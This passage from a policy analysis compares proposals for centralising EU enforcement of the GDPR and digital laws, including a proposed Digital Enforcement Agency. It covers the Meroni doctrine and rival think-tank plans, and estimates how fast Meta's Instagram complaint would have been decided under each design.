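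Under either test, having an office in Dublin would no longer determine who handled a large case. A central authority would have kept the ChatGPT case after OpenAI moved to Ireland, so the dispute that lost the Garante its €15 million fine would not have arisen. Centralization would not help collect Clearview's unpaid fines.

### Does the EU Charter require a central authority?

Bastos and Pałka recommend centralization and also argue that the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires it if only a central authority can protect people in the largest cases. Article 8 of the Charter protects personal data and requires an independent authority to control compliance with the rules. They reason that an authority that cannot do this effectively leaves the right itself unprotected. Lawmakers would still be free to choose the central authority's form.

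The argument depends on the claim that only centralization would work. Bastos and Pałka made that claim in 2023, when they could judge only the Commission's proposal for common procedural rules. The final regulation meets some of their objections. It sets a minimum time for complainants to respond, gives them a firmer right to see the evidence in the administrative file, and lets other authorities base objections on the electronic file they share as well as on the draft decision. The regulation may still fail, but a court would probably want evidence of that before finding that the Charter requires something stronger. Courts also tend to give lawmakers wide latitude in how they protect a right.

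The same reasoning rules out the Commission as the central enforcer, because it is a political body. Bastos and Pałka would accept the EDPB, the European Data Protection Supervisor or a new agency. Choosing the EDPB would give enforcement power to the body that writes the leading guidance on the GDPR. *The Digital Omnibus Won't Work Without Enforcement Reform* already objects to the EDPB's influence over the meaning of the law. When the Commission proposed to adopt binding rules on pseudonymization, which replaces names with codes, the EDPB called its own guidance a "better vehicle".

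### The Meroni doctrine

Any new EU agency also has to respect a limit that the Court of Justice set in 1958 in *Meroni*, a case about levies on scrap metal. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive tasks but not wide discretion. An agency that made policy choices would take over a responsibility that the treaties give to others. This doctrine is awkward for technology law because enforcers must decide which companies to investigate, how severely to punish them and what changes to order.

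The Court relaxed the limit in 2014, when it rejected a UK challenge to the power of ESMA, the EU markets supervisor, to ban short selling in an emergency. Short sellers sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. The Court upheld the power because EU law specified when ESMA could use it and what it had to consider, and because judges could review its decisions. An agency may therefore exercise some judgment within precise legal bounds.

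Zenner and Koomen conclude that an agency could investigate and fine technology companies on those terms. They cite the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), created in 2024, which can penalize private firms directly. This precedent shows what lawmakers now consider acceptable, but it lacks the authority of a ruling by the Court. Zenner and Koomen acknowledge that the treaties offer no legal basis designed for permanent supervisors of this kind, which would leave the new agency open to lawsuits from the companies it fined.

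Bastos and Pałka have a different answer, which works only for data protection. *Meroni* protects the institutions from losing powers to bodies the treaties do not mention, but Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly requires independent data protection authorities. They compare a central authority to the ECB, which the treaties also provide for. The comparison slightly overstates the similarity, because Article 16 does not say that the independent authorities must be European, and national ones already fill the role.

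### The Digital Enforcement Agency

Zenner and Koomen propose three steps, starting with a forum where EU regulators for data, platforms, AI, competition and other fields would share information and write joint guidance. It would be modeled on Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum and could start in 2027, but it could not issue binding orders.

In the second step, the EU would convert the European Health and Digital Executive Agency into the Digital Enforcement Agency during its 2028–2034 budget period. The existing agency manages funding programs and has offices and administrative staff in Brussels, so governments would not have to build an institution from nothing. The new agency would start with 450 to 500 people, about 350 of them from the Commission's enforcement teams, and would supervise roughly 20 to 24 companies, which would help fund it through fees.

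The agency would investigate and fine companies under the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. Its executive board would have a chair and five full-time members, no two from the same country, and the Commission would have a non-voting seat. Each stage of a case would have a deadline. If the agency missed one, an appeal board could set a binding completion date or send the matter to the EU's General Court, a stronger remedy than any in the GDPR's new procedure.

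Teams of agency staff and national officials would supervise the companies day to day. This would preserve local expertise, but the national officials could favor companies from their own countries, as the ECB's supervisory teams were stricter when fewer of their members came from the supervised bank's home country.

The agency would take over a GDPR case only if the Commission formally found that national enforcement had failed. The Commission would still decide which platforms and AI models fall under the strictest rules. Zenner and Koomen want to separate these policy decisions from enforcement, so that a foreign government would gain nothing by threatening the Commission over a fine. But a government or company could still press the Commission not to designate a platform or declare that the DPC had failed. The plan also conflicts with Bastos and Pałka's reading of the Charter, because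 a political body would decide when an independent authority loses a GDPR case.

The third step is treaty change, which would allow independent agencies for competition, cybersecurity and telecoms as well. All 27 member states would have to agree to it and ratify it. The AI Act may provide an earlier opportunity, because it requires the Commission to review the AI Office's powers and resources by August 2028 and to consider by August 2029 whether the EU needs a dedicated agency.

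### Rival plans

Some reformers would keep enforcement inside the Commission but better protect it from political influence. CERRE's *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025), from a Brussels research center, recommends separate teams for writing laws, enforcing them and running industrial policy. Its more ambitious option would split the Commission into a political executive, an impartial regulator and an agency for the internal market. Separate teams would be easy to create, but they would still answer to the same commissioners.

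According to Zenner and Koomen, CERRE later proposed a European Digital Agency that could take over the Commission's enforcement of the rules on platforms and general-purpose AI models. They add that CERRE's members include several companies that such an agency would supervise. That is a reason to read the details closely, though it would be odd for companies to want an independent agency if they expected the Commission to be lenient.

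Bruegel, another Brussels think tank, recommends an independent agency for the Digital Services Act but considers one unsuitable for the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act for now. Zenner and Koomen attribute this caution to how new the two laws are and reply that both will be settled by the next budget period. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act supports Bruegel's caution, since it changed the division of work between the AI Office and national authorities days before the Office's new powers began.

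### Meta's complaint under each design

The Instagram complaint of 25 May 2018 gives a rough idea of how much time each design could save. The estimates assume that each design was already in place that day and that the Belgian authority forwarded the complaint after six days, as it did.

The estimates for the common procedure assume that every authority used its full time limit, that a dispute about scope added three weeks, and that the EDPB took two months to decide the final dispute. Bastos and Pałka give no timetable for a central authority, so the table uses the durations of two real cases, both counted from the date of the Instagram complaint. The CNIL took 241 days to decide a complaint about Google that noyb lodged on the same day as the Instagram complaint, and the Commission took 718 days to fine X after opening proceedings. The estimates for the agency assume that the DPC missed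 its deadline for a draft, that the Commission needed six months to declare a failure, and that the agency took 15 months to finish the case.

| Scenario | Final decision | Months after the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | December 2022 | 55 |
| Common procedure, no extension | July 2020 | 26 |
| Common procedure, 12-month extension | July 2021 | 38 |
| Central authority as fast as the CNIL | January 2019 | 8 |
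| Central authority as slow as the Commission | May 2020 | 24 |
| Digital Enforcement Agency, DPC misses 15 months | August 2021 | 38 |
| Digital Enforcement Agency, DPC misses 27 months | August 2022 | 50 |

If the DPC had kept to the new deadlines, the case would have ended 17 to 29 months sooner without leaving Dublin. Meta would have had to stop relying on the contract basis in autumn 2020 instead of spring 2023. A central authority working at the Commission's pace would have been only about two months faster than the DPC working without an extension. The eight-month scenario is probably too optimistic, because the CNIL did not have to regulate a whole continent.

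Moving the case would have helped most if the DPC had ignored the deadlines, which it can do under the new regulation without invalidating its decision. The agency would then have taken over the case, but slowly, because it would have had to wait for the DPC to fail first. If the DPC had produced its lenient draft on time, the agency would not have stepped in unless the Commission had counted a legal mistake as a failure. The EDPB would still have had to correct the draft, as it did in 2022.

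None of the designs would have prevented Meta from appealing. An earlier decision would also have come years before the Court of Justice settled the contract question in July 2023, so Meta would have had more room to challenge the decision.

### The case for national authorities

Zenner and Koomen write that Germany, like Ireland, has resisted standalone EU regulators, in its case to defend the powers of its federal and state authorities. The sources they cite date from 2021, when governments were negotiating the Digital Services Act. Those governments later gave the Commission the main responsibility for the largest platforms, so their resistance has limits.

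The DPC has spent eight years learning how these companies work, though Ireland's interest in keeping the cases is easy to criticize. Leyva Ferzuli and Celeste would build on national expertise by strengthening the DPC's budget and independence, and by sharing enforcement among several national authorities with different specialties. They note that Irish residents bear much of the cost of enforcing the law for all of Europe. Sharing the work would relieve them, but without clear rules about who does what, companies would exploit new disputes about competence.

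Germany's objection has more to do with its constitution. Its states have their own data protection authorities. Hamburg's planned to ban Meta's AI training, and Berlin's reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google. A central regulator would take such cases away from officials who answer to a regional public.

National enforcement also keeps complaints close to users, but De Gregorio and Vicinanza point out that people could still complain to their national authority while a central body investigated. Verfassungsblog's *The Looming Enforcement Crisis in European Digital Policy* (2025) notes that the Court of Justice requires national data protection authorities to be completely independent, a standard that does not yet extend to the market surveillance authorities under the AI Act. Moving data protection cases to a body with weaker guarantees of independence could make enforcement more political.

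The best reason to keep several enforcers is that one may act when another is captured, overworked or uninterested. The Garante acted against OpenAI within four months of ChatGPT's launch, and Norway banned Meta's advertising while the DPC was still assessing it. If one EU agency had held both cases exclusively and given them low priority, neither authority could have acted.

Most authorities already have to wait under the GDPR while the lead authority works, which weakens this defense of the one-stop-shop. The Garante was free to act only because OpenAI had no European office, and Norway had to use an emergency power. The EU could keep that power in a central system, letting a national authority impose a three-month ban in its own territory even while the agency held the case. Bastos and Pałka would instead give the central authority exclusive control of its cases.
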